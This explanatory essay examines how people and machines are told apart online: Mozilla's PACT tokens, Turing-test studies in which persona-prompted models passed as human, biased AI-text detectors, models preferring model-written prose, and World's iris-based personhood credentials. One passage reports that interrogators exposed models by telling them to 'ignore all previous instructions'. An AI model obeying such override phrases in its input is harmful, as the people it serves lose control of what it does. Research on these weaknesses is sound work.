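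Mozilla's explanation of the design starts with the harm that bots do, most of which comes from volume. A program that posts a million spam messages does far more damage than one person posting spam by hand. A site that could limit how much each visitor does would not need to know who or what the visitor was. But the limit has to depend on something scarce, or an attacker could keep returning as a new visitor.

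Apple has used its own devices as the scarce thing since 2022. An iPhone can obtain a limited number of anonymous tokens, which its owner can present to websites. Mozilla objects that if such systems spread, access to the web would depend on buying expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. PACT would accept other scarce things, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. It would work in three steps:

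1. A site that already knows the user, such as a newspaper she subscribes to, gives her browser a batch of tokens called endorsements.
2. When she visits a shop for the first time, her browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential. The shop, or a service acting for it, learns that the endorsement came from some site it trusts, but not which one.
3. The credential contains a hidden balance. The shop can raise it after good behaviour and lower it after bad, without seeing the total or linking her visits together.

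An agent could carry its user's credential. If the shop's limit were 50 requests an hour and she had made 10 herself, the agent could make 40 more. Any bad behaviour by the agent would also count against her. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could vouch for it, and each site could decide whether to trust that company.

PACT would not show that a visitor is human. A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is one distinct human, but a man with two phone numbers might obtain two PACT credentials. PACT may still be good enough for a shop that only wants to prevent mass buying. Someone who types with one finger or never moves a mouse would also no longer have to behave like a typical human to get in.

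Because of this anonymity, the shop cannot tell which site vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every newcomer the same starting balance. Mozilla expects the weakest source of endorsements to determine that balance in practice. A shop that trusted both a free email service and a bank would have to treat the bank's customers as cautiously as the email users.

Nobody could yet use PACT at the end of July 2026, when Manic wrote about it. Mozilla said in June that many details remained open and that the whole system needed rigorous privacy and security analysis. The partners plan to submit it to internet standards bodies.

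A critic at ai.rud.is (2026) objects that PACT would fail legitimate visitors whom no site vouches for, including people who use alternative browsers or Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. The critic also expects attackers to collect endorsements in bulk, and companies to respond by requiring approved hardware after all.

Mozilla answers the first objection by saying that a visitor without endorsements could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, so she would be no worse off than today. That is true only if site owners keep the alternative usable. Once most customers have credentials, an owner loses little by making the CAPTCHA harder, and some blind people without endorsements would still face it.

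## Conversation and writing: when people are judged to be machines

The judge is a person in the imitation game, from which CAPTCHAs take their name. Alan Turing proposed the game in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the usual form. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The interrogator then decides which one is human, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell.

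### Why the verdict is comparative

In a three-party Turing test, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so choosing the machine means rejecting the person. If a machine wins 30% of its games, interrogators have judged a real person to be the machine in 30% of them. The result compares the two witnesses and doesn't measure how human either seems on their own. A convincing person can lose to a more convincing machine, and a dull person can still win if the program is bad.

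A two-party Turing test measures how often people are judged to be machines, because the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether that witness is human. In a 1952 discussion, Turing wanted the jury in such a test to face a real man some of the time, so that it could not say "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. In two recent tests, interrogators rejected about a third of the human witnesses, although no machine was competing with them. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online test in which interrogators judged 66% of the human witnesses to be human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled test with five-minute conversations, in which the figures were 67% for humans, 54% for GPT-4 and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

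Both versions test behaviour, as Descartes's language test did, but the interrogator can only compare that behaviour with an idea of how people usually talk. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) therefore calls the game a test of normality rather than humanity. Turing wanted average people as interrogators, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) suggests one reason: he expected experts to explain away any intelligence whose workings they understood. An average interrogator may be fairer to the machine, but not necessarily to an unusual person.

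### The hidden humans of the Loebner contests

The Loebner Prize, a contest first held in 1991, rewarded the program that judges found most humanlike. The organisers hid people, called confederates, among the programs. Some judges took these people for machines, an error that Shah and Henry named the confederate effect in 2005.

At the first contest, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay for a computer when she answered questions about Shakespeare. One thought no human would know so much about him. In 2003, two judges rated a hidden woman "definitely a machine" and two rated a hidden man the same way, with one judge giving both people that score.

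Unusual English did not always count against a person. In 2006, two native English-speaking judges each compared Jabberwacky, a prize-winning program, with a hidden human who had learned English as a second language. The human came across better in conversation. Programs were then so poor at conversation that almost any coherent person could outdo them.

The 2008 final had 96 tests. Children and teenagers took part as judges and as hidden humans, and some judges faced two humans or two machines. A judge who assumed that every pair contained one human and one machine would have had to call a person a machine when both were human. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students served as judges and published an evaluation of the contest. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, objected that Floridi's group had taken part in only nine of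 the 96 tests and had drawn false conclusions from too little evidence.

In *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, Warwick and Shah (2015) examined transcripts of conversations in which judges mistook people for machines, from tests held at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012. They looked for the cause partly in the judges' questioning strategies. In another paper, on tests with 30 judges at the Royal Society in London, they examined conversations that left the judge unsure which party was human. They chose these transcripts because the judges had struggled, so the transcripts help explain the errors but cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

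### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen first released the results of their three-party test as a preprint in 2025. The test had 284 participants, 126 of them undergraduates in San Diego and 158 recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes. The median game contained only eight messages.

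The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it some background, such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators rejected the human witness.

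| Machine beside the human | Humans rejected by students | Humans rejected by Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games (73%), so interrogators picked the real person in only 69. The human witnesses in every row came from the same two groups, but their rejection rate ranged from roughly a fifth to nearly three-quarters depending on which machine they were paired with. The 73% therefore does not mean that 73% of people seem like machines. Across all 1,023 games, interrogators rejected the human 479 times.

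Jones and Bergen explain the 73% by noting that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human and of an AI. A model can match their idea of a human better than a real person does. The model also had detailed advice on whom to imitate, which the people did not. The researchers suggest that humans might have done as well with instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

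The interrogators most often cited style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation went. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, because language models can answer questions on so many subjects. But the same reasoning would have counted against Clay, and it would still count against a courteous, well-read person who spells carefully.

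Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or used a known trick for disrupting models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Students were right more often than Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but most of them still judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human rather than a fellow student.

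Because five minutes is short, the researchers repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. In 396 games with 205 participants, interrogators mistook the human for the machine 59% of the time when the machine was GPT-5, 56% when it was LLaMa and 17% when it was ELIZA. The fall from 73% to 59% may be due to the different model, the extra time or the new participants, but the extra time clearly did not make the human easy to identify.

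In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers expected Finnish language and culture to give people an advantage. In 36 games, the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is too small to establish that judges were guessing, because the 33 verdicts that named a human are compatible with a true accuracy from about 34% to 69%.

Other experiments used group discussions. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and some models still passed as human. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell human discussions from artificial ones in a social-media style. They did worse when Llama 3 70B had written the artificial discussions than when GPT-4o had. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

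People still detect machines more often in speech than in text. None of the voice systems tested for *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed. Listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, and those who knew it least 64.2%. Jones and Bergen found no such benefit from knowing about AI in their text conversations. Synthetic voices reading scripts very close to real conversations also did worse than people, which suggests that part of the difference was in the sound rather than the words. A person who speaks through a synthetic voice because of a disability would lack the natural sound that helps listeners recognise other speakers as human.

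In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human. The advice is sensible, but if people require more evidence before accepting someone as human, they will mistake more humans for machines, unless they also get better at telling the two apart.

### When the judge is a machine

In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine is the judge. He was interested in "naive psychology", the everyday ability to attribute minds to oneself and others. A machine would pass if it told humans from machines as well as human judges do, so it could make many errors and still pass if people made as many.

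Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to read transcripts from the 2023 online test and judge whether each witness was human. They also gave transcripts to people, whom they called displaced judges because these readers could not ask the witness questions. Both the models and the displaced judges were less accurate than the original interrogators, and both judged the best-performing GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the real people.

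Both models are now old, and newer ones do considerably better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various programs on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The programs had to identify which conversation in each pair involved a human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77.9% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these pairs.

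The averages conceal how much depended on the persona prompt:

| Judge | Correct, machine without persona | Correct, machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

A few lines of instruction to the witness were enough to make Opus 4.6 reject the human in about 41% of pairs. GPTZero was hardly affected by the persona, but it distinguished ELIZA from a human only 59% of the time, whereas Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 always did. GPTZero detects statistical patterns that language models leave in text. ELIZA's conversation is plainly mechanical, but it doesn't contain those patterns because simple rules produce the replies.

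These results probably overstate the judges' ability. The best judges were released after the models they were judging and may have been trained on text from those models. Hager and colleagues did not test witnesses as recent as the judges. The interrogators were also trying to expose the machine, so the transcripts contain more evidence than an ordinary chat would.

GPTZero's score also depended on comparing two conversations. When it labelled single conversations from the witness's words alone, its accuracy fell to 77.4%. A teacher with a suspicious essay faces this harder task, because they have no second essay to compare it with, where one of the two is known to be by a person and the other by a machine.

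### AI-text detectors and honest writers

Many detectors rely on how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; at one in fifty, it is 50. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text often has low perplexity, and a detector can treat this as a sign of a machine. People writing in a second language may also keep to common words and familiar constructions, which lowers their text's perplexity.

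In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13, and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but on average they labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as written by AI. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was easier for a language model to predict.

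A second detector is a much weaker check on the first than it appears to be. If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have had at most about three misclassified essays in common. They had 18 in common because they were responding to the same features of the prose.

The 61.2% figure is not a good estimate for present products. The sample was small and came from one exam and one website, and the detectors date from the first months after ChatGPT appeared. The bias is also not inevitable. In 2024, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which runs both TOEFL and the GRE, reported that detectors they had built for GRE essays were nearly perfect and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Those detectors were trained on the kind of essay they would judge, an advantage that a general product may not have.

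Autistic writers may face a similar problem if they prefer regular sentences and set phrases. In 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on Moira Olmsted, an autistic student who described her writing style as formulaic. She received a zero after a detector flagged her work as AI-generated, though the university later changed the grade. Her case makes the risk plausible, but measuring it would require comparing detectors' error rates on essays by autistic and other students.

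Makers of detectors reply that their error rates are low. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, has claimed that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if the detector finds at least 20% AI writing in it. If the rate were exactly 1% and 10,000 students each submitted one essay they had written themselves, the detector would wrongly flag 100 of them.

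How much a teacher can trust an accusation depends on how many students cheat. The detector in the next table catches 80% of model-written essays.

| Essays written by AI, out of 10,000 | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false accusation. If the errors instead depend on how a student writes, most students face a lower risk and a few are accused repeatedly.

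A 1% average could also hide a much higher error rate for a minority, as in the earlier example of people with atypical bodies. If 5% of honest students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them and 0.5% of the others, the overall rate is still just under 1%, but the second-language writers receive about half of the false accusations.

A detector estimates whether a model produced the words, but a teacher wants to know whether the student did the work. A student may have done the research and the thinking before asking a model to correct her English. A teacher can learn more about who did the work from drafts, notes or a conversation about the essay. Relying on conversation alone would also lead teachers to wrongly reject some students, such as those who know the subject but struggle to speak under pressure.

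### Models that prefer the prose of models

A program can put human writers at a disadvantage without judging who wrote a text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The test covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. The prompts asked the model to recommend one item and did not mention authorship.

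The researchers tried to keep the comparison fair. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of facts, and each model wrote its version from that list and the product's title. For the abstracts, the researchers asked for roughly the same length as the human ones. They also showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to choose whichever text comes first.

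This last habit usually makes a real preference look weaker, rather than creating a false one. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and in the other 20% picks the AI-written text nine times in ten. If each pair is shown in both orders, the model picks AI-written text in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of cases, compared with 90% when its choice depends on content.

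A preference for AI-written text might only mean that the text was better. Laurito and colleagues therefore also gave the choice to human research assistants who did not know who had written each text. The table shows how often each group chose the AI-written version.

| Item | Text by GPT-4: people | Text by GPT-4: models | Text by GPT-3.5: people | Text by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
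| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. The human figures come from only 13 assistants, six for each kind of item, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary. They treat human preferences as a plausible upper limit on real differences in quality. This is reasonable for an advertisement aimed at shoppers but less convincing for a scientific abstract, where an assistant from another field might miss a real advantage in clarity or completeness.

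The quality of the human texts also matters, because preferring good AI prose to careless human prose would not be bias. In *Reply to Yu et al*, a response to published criticism, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put considerable effort into their abstracts. Wikipedia volunteers wrote the film summaries.

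Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the original data and confirmed the main finding. He then tested whether each model preferred its own prose to that of other models. Across the three kinds of item, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is not distinguishable from zero. The test would probably have detected an effect of about 3.4 points or more. The models seem to prefer the same kind of writing, but these data don't show that any of them recognised its own.

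The experiment therefore shows a bias against typical human prose more clearly than a bias against humans. A shopkeeper who has a model rewrite her advertisement would gain an advantage over a rival who cannot afford a good model or prefers his own words. The experiment also does not show whether the models were biased against human prose in general or reacted to signs of an author's class, nationality or first language. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

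A job applicant who has a model polish her letter may do better if a language model ranks the applications, but worse if the employer first runs them through an AI-text detector.

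## Iris scans and personhood credentials: proof from the body

Programs can now imitate much of the way people click, type and write, so some designers look for evidence that somebody has already examined a visitor's body or papers, instead of judging the visitor by what they do online. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) bases this approach on the inability of AI systems to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. A user proves once, offline, that she is human and receives a digital token that no program can forge. She then shows websites the token instead of solving puzzles.

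### Human, distinct and present

Suppose a concert promoter wants to sell one ticket to each fan. He needs to know that a buyer is human and has not already bought a ticket under another name. He also needs to know that she is the person who passed the check, not someone who borrowed or bought that person's token.

A liveness check can show that someone is human, but the same person can pass it a hundred times and open a hundred accounts. CAPTCHAs have the same weakness, according to Worldcoin's early white paper (copy hosted by WorldDAO). Face unlocking can show that the person holding a phone is the one who set it up, but that person can set up ten phones. To show that someone hasn't already enrolled, a system has to compare them with everyone who enrolled before.

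Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* treats whether a user is a particular named individual as a separate question. A bank needs to know the answer, but the promoter doesn't, and a token that revealed it would let him track his customers.

### From the Orb to the website

World, known as Worldcoin until 2024, runs the best-known system that tries to establish all this without learning anyone's name. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed it. World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026), a white paper published in March, argues that the job requires purpose-built hardware and modern cryptography. Enrolment and use go roughly as follows:

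1. The user installs an app. According to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), which compares several identity systems, she enters a phone number, a username and a password and connects a Google or Apple storage account. The app creates two linked numbers, a secret key that stays on her phone and a public key.
2. She visits an Orb, a spherical scanner that photographs her eyes and face and checks that a living person is in front of it.
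3. Software turns the pattern of her iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, into an iris code of 12,800 bits. It also makes a mask, which marks bits that are unreliable, for example because an eyelid or a reflection covered that part of the iris.
4. Servers compare the code with every code already enrolled. If none is similar enough, they add hers to the register and her public key to a list of verified humans.
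5. The Orb encrypts the photographs, sends them to her phone and deletes its own copies, according to a description by World that appears in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.
6. When a website asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

She proves to the website that she holds the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. Her phone also combines the secret key with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. The promoter sees the same pseudonym whenever she returns, so he can refuse her a second ticket. A dating site sees an unrelated pseudonym, so the two companies cannot use the credential to find out that they share a customer.

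Websites therefore never receive an iris code, but somebody has to store the codes. World splits each one between several servers. In the simplest version, for each bit of the code, one server stores a random bit and another stores a bit that matches it if the real bit is 0 and differs if it is 1. Neither stored bit reveals anything alone, but the servers can jointly calculate how similar two codes are. A World executive told Biometric Update that the system in effect checks whether a code is already in this database.

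*AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) criticised Worldcoin for keeping iris data on centralised servers and for not making the scanner fully open source. Splitting the iris codes across several servers partly answers the complaint about storage. Privacy Guides (2025) still objects that data derived from the scan exists somewhere and that criminals could steal it. A thief who broke into one server would get only random-looking bits, and even with a complete iris code could not use the credential without the secret key. But if enough of the servers' operators pooled their shares, they could reconstruct the codes, and people cannot change their irises as they can their passwords.

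### How two iris codes can match by accident

TACEO, the firm that worked on World's cryptography, publishes a simplified version of the comparison. The program ignores every bit that either mask marks as unreliable, then calculates the share of the remaining bits that differ between the two codes. If 10,000 bits remain and 2,000 of them differ, the share is 0.20.

Codes from unrelated eyes agree about half the time by chance, so the share of bits that differ is usually close to 0.50. Two pictures of the same eye give a much lower share, though not zero, because focus, light and pupil size vary. The program declares a match when the share falls below a threshold. Tilting the head rotates the pattern, so World's system tries each new code in 31 slightly different rotations, as *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) explains. Checking one newcomer's code against 10 million enrolled codes therefore takes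 310 million comparisons.

Neighbouring bits in a 12,800-bit iris code tend to vary together, so the code contains much less independent information than its length suggests. Suppose it varies only as much as 250 coin tosses. The share of bits that differ between unrelated eyes would then follow a bell curve around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.032. At a threshold of 0.35, two unrelated codes would match about once in a million comparisons, and at 0.31 about once in a billion. Trying 31 rotations could make accidental matches up to 31 times as common.

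A lower threshold also makes the system more likely to miss a real match. If a man returns and his second picture is poor, the system may treat him as new and give him another credential. Engineers call this a false non-match. In a false match, the system mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled and refuses her a credential, even though the Orb has already accepted her as human.

### Why a larger register refuses more newcomers

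The chance of refusing a newcomer by mistake grows with the number of people enrolled, because the system compares her with all of them. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number enrolled, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to f × N while that product is small. With a false-match rate of one in a billion and 10 million people enrolled, it is about 1%. The table assumes that comparisons are independent.

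| False-match rate | 10 million enrolled | 100 million enrolled | 8 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One in 100 million | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| One in a billion | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| One in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.8% |

With a false match rate of one in a billion per comparison, a register that grew from nothing to 10 million people would wrongly refuse about 50,000 applicants. The risk would rise from almost zero for the first applicants to about 1% for the last, so a successful trial in one city is weak evidence that the system would work for the whole world.

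Published error rates for iris scanning vary widely. The early white paper, in WorldDAO's copy, cites one system with a false-match rate of one in 100 million and a false non-match rate of 4.5%. The paper's own conservative estimate for scanning outdoors was a false-match rate of one in a million and a false non-match rate of 0.5%. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, has certified iris readers with a false-match rate of one in 100,000. That is adequate for comparing a person with the single record they claim is theirs, but against a register of 10 million it would produce about 100 false matches for each new person checked.

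Using both eyes makes a global register look much more feasible. A system could refuse a newcomer only when both eyes match the same enrolled person. If the outdoor estimate is the rate for a single eye and errors in the two eyes are independent, this rule lowers the false-match rate to one in a trillion. It also raises the false non-match rate to about 1%, because a poor picture of either eye is enough to make the system miss a returning applicant.

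A woman with one eye would not get this benefit. If the system had a false match rate of one in a million for a single iris and 10 million people enrolled, it would almost certainly mistake her for one of them and refuse her. A better photograph might not help, since the irises themselves may be similar. She would also find it hard to appeal, because enrolment is anonymous and the staff can't find out whose code resembles hers and ask that person to come in.

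World argues in the white paper that comparing faces is too inaccurate for this task and would exclude billions of people. The arithmetic supports the general point, since any method with a false-match rate of one in a million stops working well before 10 million enrolments. Whether iris scans are accurate enough depends on the rates that Orbs achieve with ordinary visitors, and a laboratory figure is weak evidence of those rates.

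### One credential from each of several issuers

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two requirements, which an issuer can meet with or without biometrics, so the idea is broader than an iris scan.

- Credential limits: an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential and takes steps against theft and transfer, such as expiry dates or repeated checks.
- Unlinkable pseudonymity: a website knows the holder only by a pseudonym, and neither websites nor the issuer can trace or connect her activity, even if they work together.

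"Personhood credentials" uses "person" to mean a human being, and says that this implies no view on whether an AI system could be a moral or legal person. A machine that met Locke's definition of a person would still not be eligible for a credential.

A state could issue one credential to everyone with a tax number. A passport could also serve as evidence, because its holder once had to go through checks in person. The government of British Columbia already issues something similar.

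Adler and colleagues favour letting each person get one credential from each of a limited number of issuers. If people could collect unlimited credentials, the system would not stop someone from opening a thousand accounts. If a single issuer gave everyone exactly one credential, deception would be harder, but that issuer could set its own terms or shut people out.

If there were five issuers, a website that accepted all of them would let one person open five accounts. Someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from at least 2,000 people. Accepting only one issuer would raise that number to 10,000, but it would also shut out everyone that issuer had turned away, including some honest people.

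A credential also doesn't make its holder honest. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a swindler can run one dating profile on his own credential. They expect him to do less damage with one profile than with hundreds, and if the site catches him, it can stop him from signing up again. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, want to let people show that they are reputable as well as real and unique.

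### Lending, selling and handing over a credential

A person who has passed every check can still let someone else use their credential. World's white paper warns of "human farms", comparable to call centres, where workers would prove their humanity all day on behalf of AI agents, and gives this as a reason to check for uniqueness. But a uniqueness check only limits each worker to one credential, so a farm with a thousand workers could still provide a thousand.

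Idena, a small blockchain network launched in 2019, required its members to prove regularly that they were unique humans, and rewarded them with its currency. The checks filtered out bots, but pools of accounts soon formed. Organisers controlled most of these pools, and at best they paid real people to pass the checks and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. As a result, many accounts belonged to real, distinct people but were used by someone else.

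How often people sell their credentials will depend largely on the price, and a ticket tout can pay far more to borrow one than a spammer can. Limiting what each credential can do therefore reduces the temptation to sell it. Adler and colleagues also recommend expiry dates and fresh checks.

World uses a face check for this, in which software compares the user's selfie with a face image that matches her credential. *BioBind* (2026), which proposes a rival design, distinguishes two versions. World's existing Face Auth compares the images on the user's phone. In a draft specification, closed software compares them inside a protected area of a cloud server, which receives the raw pictures. A second draft ties the result to the user's credential and to the website's specific request, so that nobody can reuse an old result.

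Such a check makes it harder to sell a phone with a credential on it and disappear, but the seller can still look into the camera whenever the buyer pays her to. It also brings back the difficulties of face checks. A man with facial paralysis could enrol at an Orb without trouble and then fail the selfie meant to confirm that he is still the one using his credential.

Coercion is harder to prevent than sale. A violent partner or an employer can make someone enrol or pass a check on demand, and the system accepts her because she is a living, distinct person who is present. She could revoke her credential later, but Adler and colleagues note that if revoking and replacing a credential is very easy, people can use the process to collect several. Making it harder lets the person who controls her credential keep it for longer.

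### People without usable irises, children and people who refuse

An iris scanner cannot enrol people who were born without irises or have lost both eyes. An artificial eye has a painted iris, which a liveness check should reject. Involuntary eye movements or a drooping eyelid can spoil the image, and people who live far from an Orb or have no suitable phone may never be scanned.

World registers nobody under 18, according to Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. Children have usable irises, so the age limit is a policy choice. It is a sensible one, since a child can hardly consent to a permanent record of her body. But a website that accepted only World's credential would treat a 16-year-old like a bot.

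People who refuse verification on principle may have that refusal held against them. Adler and colleagues concede that others might discount what unverified people write, or even label it disinformation. Refusing looks more suspicious as more people verify themselves. They suggest that credentials will do less harm if websites use them for optional extras and keep the basic service open to everyone. That is good advice, but websites have a commercial reason to ignore it.

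Identity documents are the most widely available alternative. World says in its white paper that they are ineffective and create a risk of surveillance. A person with two nationalities can hold two passports, and a government can issue papers to people who do not exist, but these are reasons to limit what any one issuer can do. A well-designed credential would also prevent the government from seeing where its holder used it. World already accepts documents for some purposes. Biometric Update's *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* describes software that lets users prove facts such as their age from documents stored on their phones.

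Requiring documents excludes a different group. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification. The digital-rights group EFF adds that having a document is not a simple yes-or-no matter for most people. A licence may have expired, for example, or show a former name.

People can also vouch for one another. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that if four verified humans all say Emily is human, she probably is. BrightID, which uses this method, has people scan codes on each other's phones. The method requires no iris scan or passport, but it suits people with many connections, and a group of friends could vouch for members they had invented.

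No single method includes everyone, so a website would reach the most people by accepting several. Someone without irises could use a passport, and a refugee without papers could scan her irises or have friends vouch for her. Some people could then open more than one account, and the site would have to tolerate that.

### Control over who counts as verified

An organisation that issues these credentials can decide who receives them, and a dishonest one could create credentials for people who don't exist. Cryptography doesn't help with this, because a website can verify that a credential came from the issuer but not that a real person stood in front of the scanner. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits. They also warn that a hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents, for instance by controlling access to the hardware.

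World's critics think it gives a few people too much power. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* pointed out that the core team and investors had been allotted 25% of the project's tokens, which allowed a small group to influence its decisions. World replies that influence is already concentrated among those who can afford bots and purchased accounts, and that proof of humanity would reverse this. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* is skeptical and says the project shows a desire to rule the world. World's reply is a fair argument for some credential of this kind, but it doesn't justify having one company issue it.

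The same article reports an opposite view from Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity. He thinks private companies cannot provide the foundation for proof online and that states should endorse a digital identity that citizens hold themselves. Public rules would then set out who may issue and revoke it, and what happens when the system fails. In a democracy, people could hold the government to account more easily than a company.

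Having several issuers would reduce these dangers, but websites may prefer to deal only with the largest. The proposal's origins have also attracted attention, because two of its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World's developer. Adler and colleagues say they do not endorse World or any other system.

### Regulators and platforms in late 2026

Authorities in several countries have objected to how World collects iris data. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* listed Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places where World had faced a ban or other enforcement. These measures vary in severity, and some governments have lifted earlier restrictions. Meanwhile, World has opened in Italy, with Orbs in Rome.

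Kenya went furthest towards undoing enrolments. Its data protection office found that Tools for Humanity had not carried out a required risk assessment before it began scanning. It also ruled that paying people cryptocurrency to register violated the requirement that they submit their data voluntarily. The office has since confirmed that the company deleted the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans.

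The ruling on payment is the more serious one for the project. World needs very many users before its credential is useful to websites, and free tokens attract them effectively. But the tokens appeal most to people who need the money, and that need makes their consent the most doubtful.

Any system of this kind that deletes a woman's iris code can no longer recognise her, so she could enrol again as a new person. An issuer that keeps the code can prevent this, but it has to hold data about her body after she has asked to leave.

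Many more companies have agreed to accept World's credential than in earlier years. In April, World announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, Docusign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck. On Zoom, enrolled participants can use a face check to show that they are not a deepfake, a synthetic video of a person. Biometric Update reports that in March World introduced AgentKit, which lets AI agents act for verified humans. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a set of tools for banks that World launched in October.

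The public has been slower to join. World's developer said in the spring that 18 million people had scanned their irises. That is three times the sign-ups it had announced in July 2024, but only about 0.2% of humanity. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the company has struggled to persuade everyday internet users. The World Foundation raised $52 million in July by selling tokens (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026).

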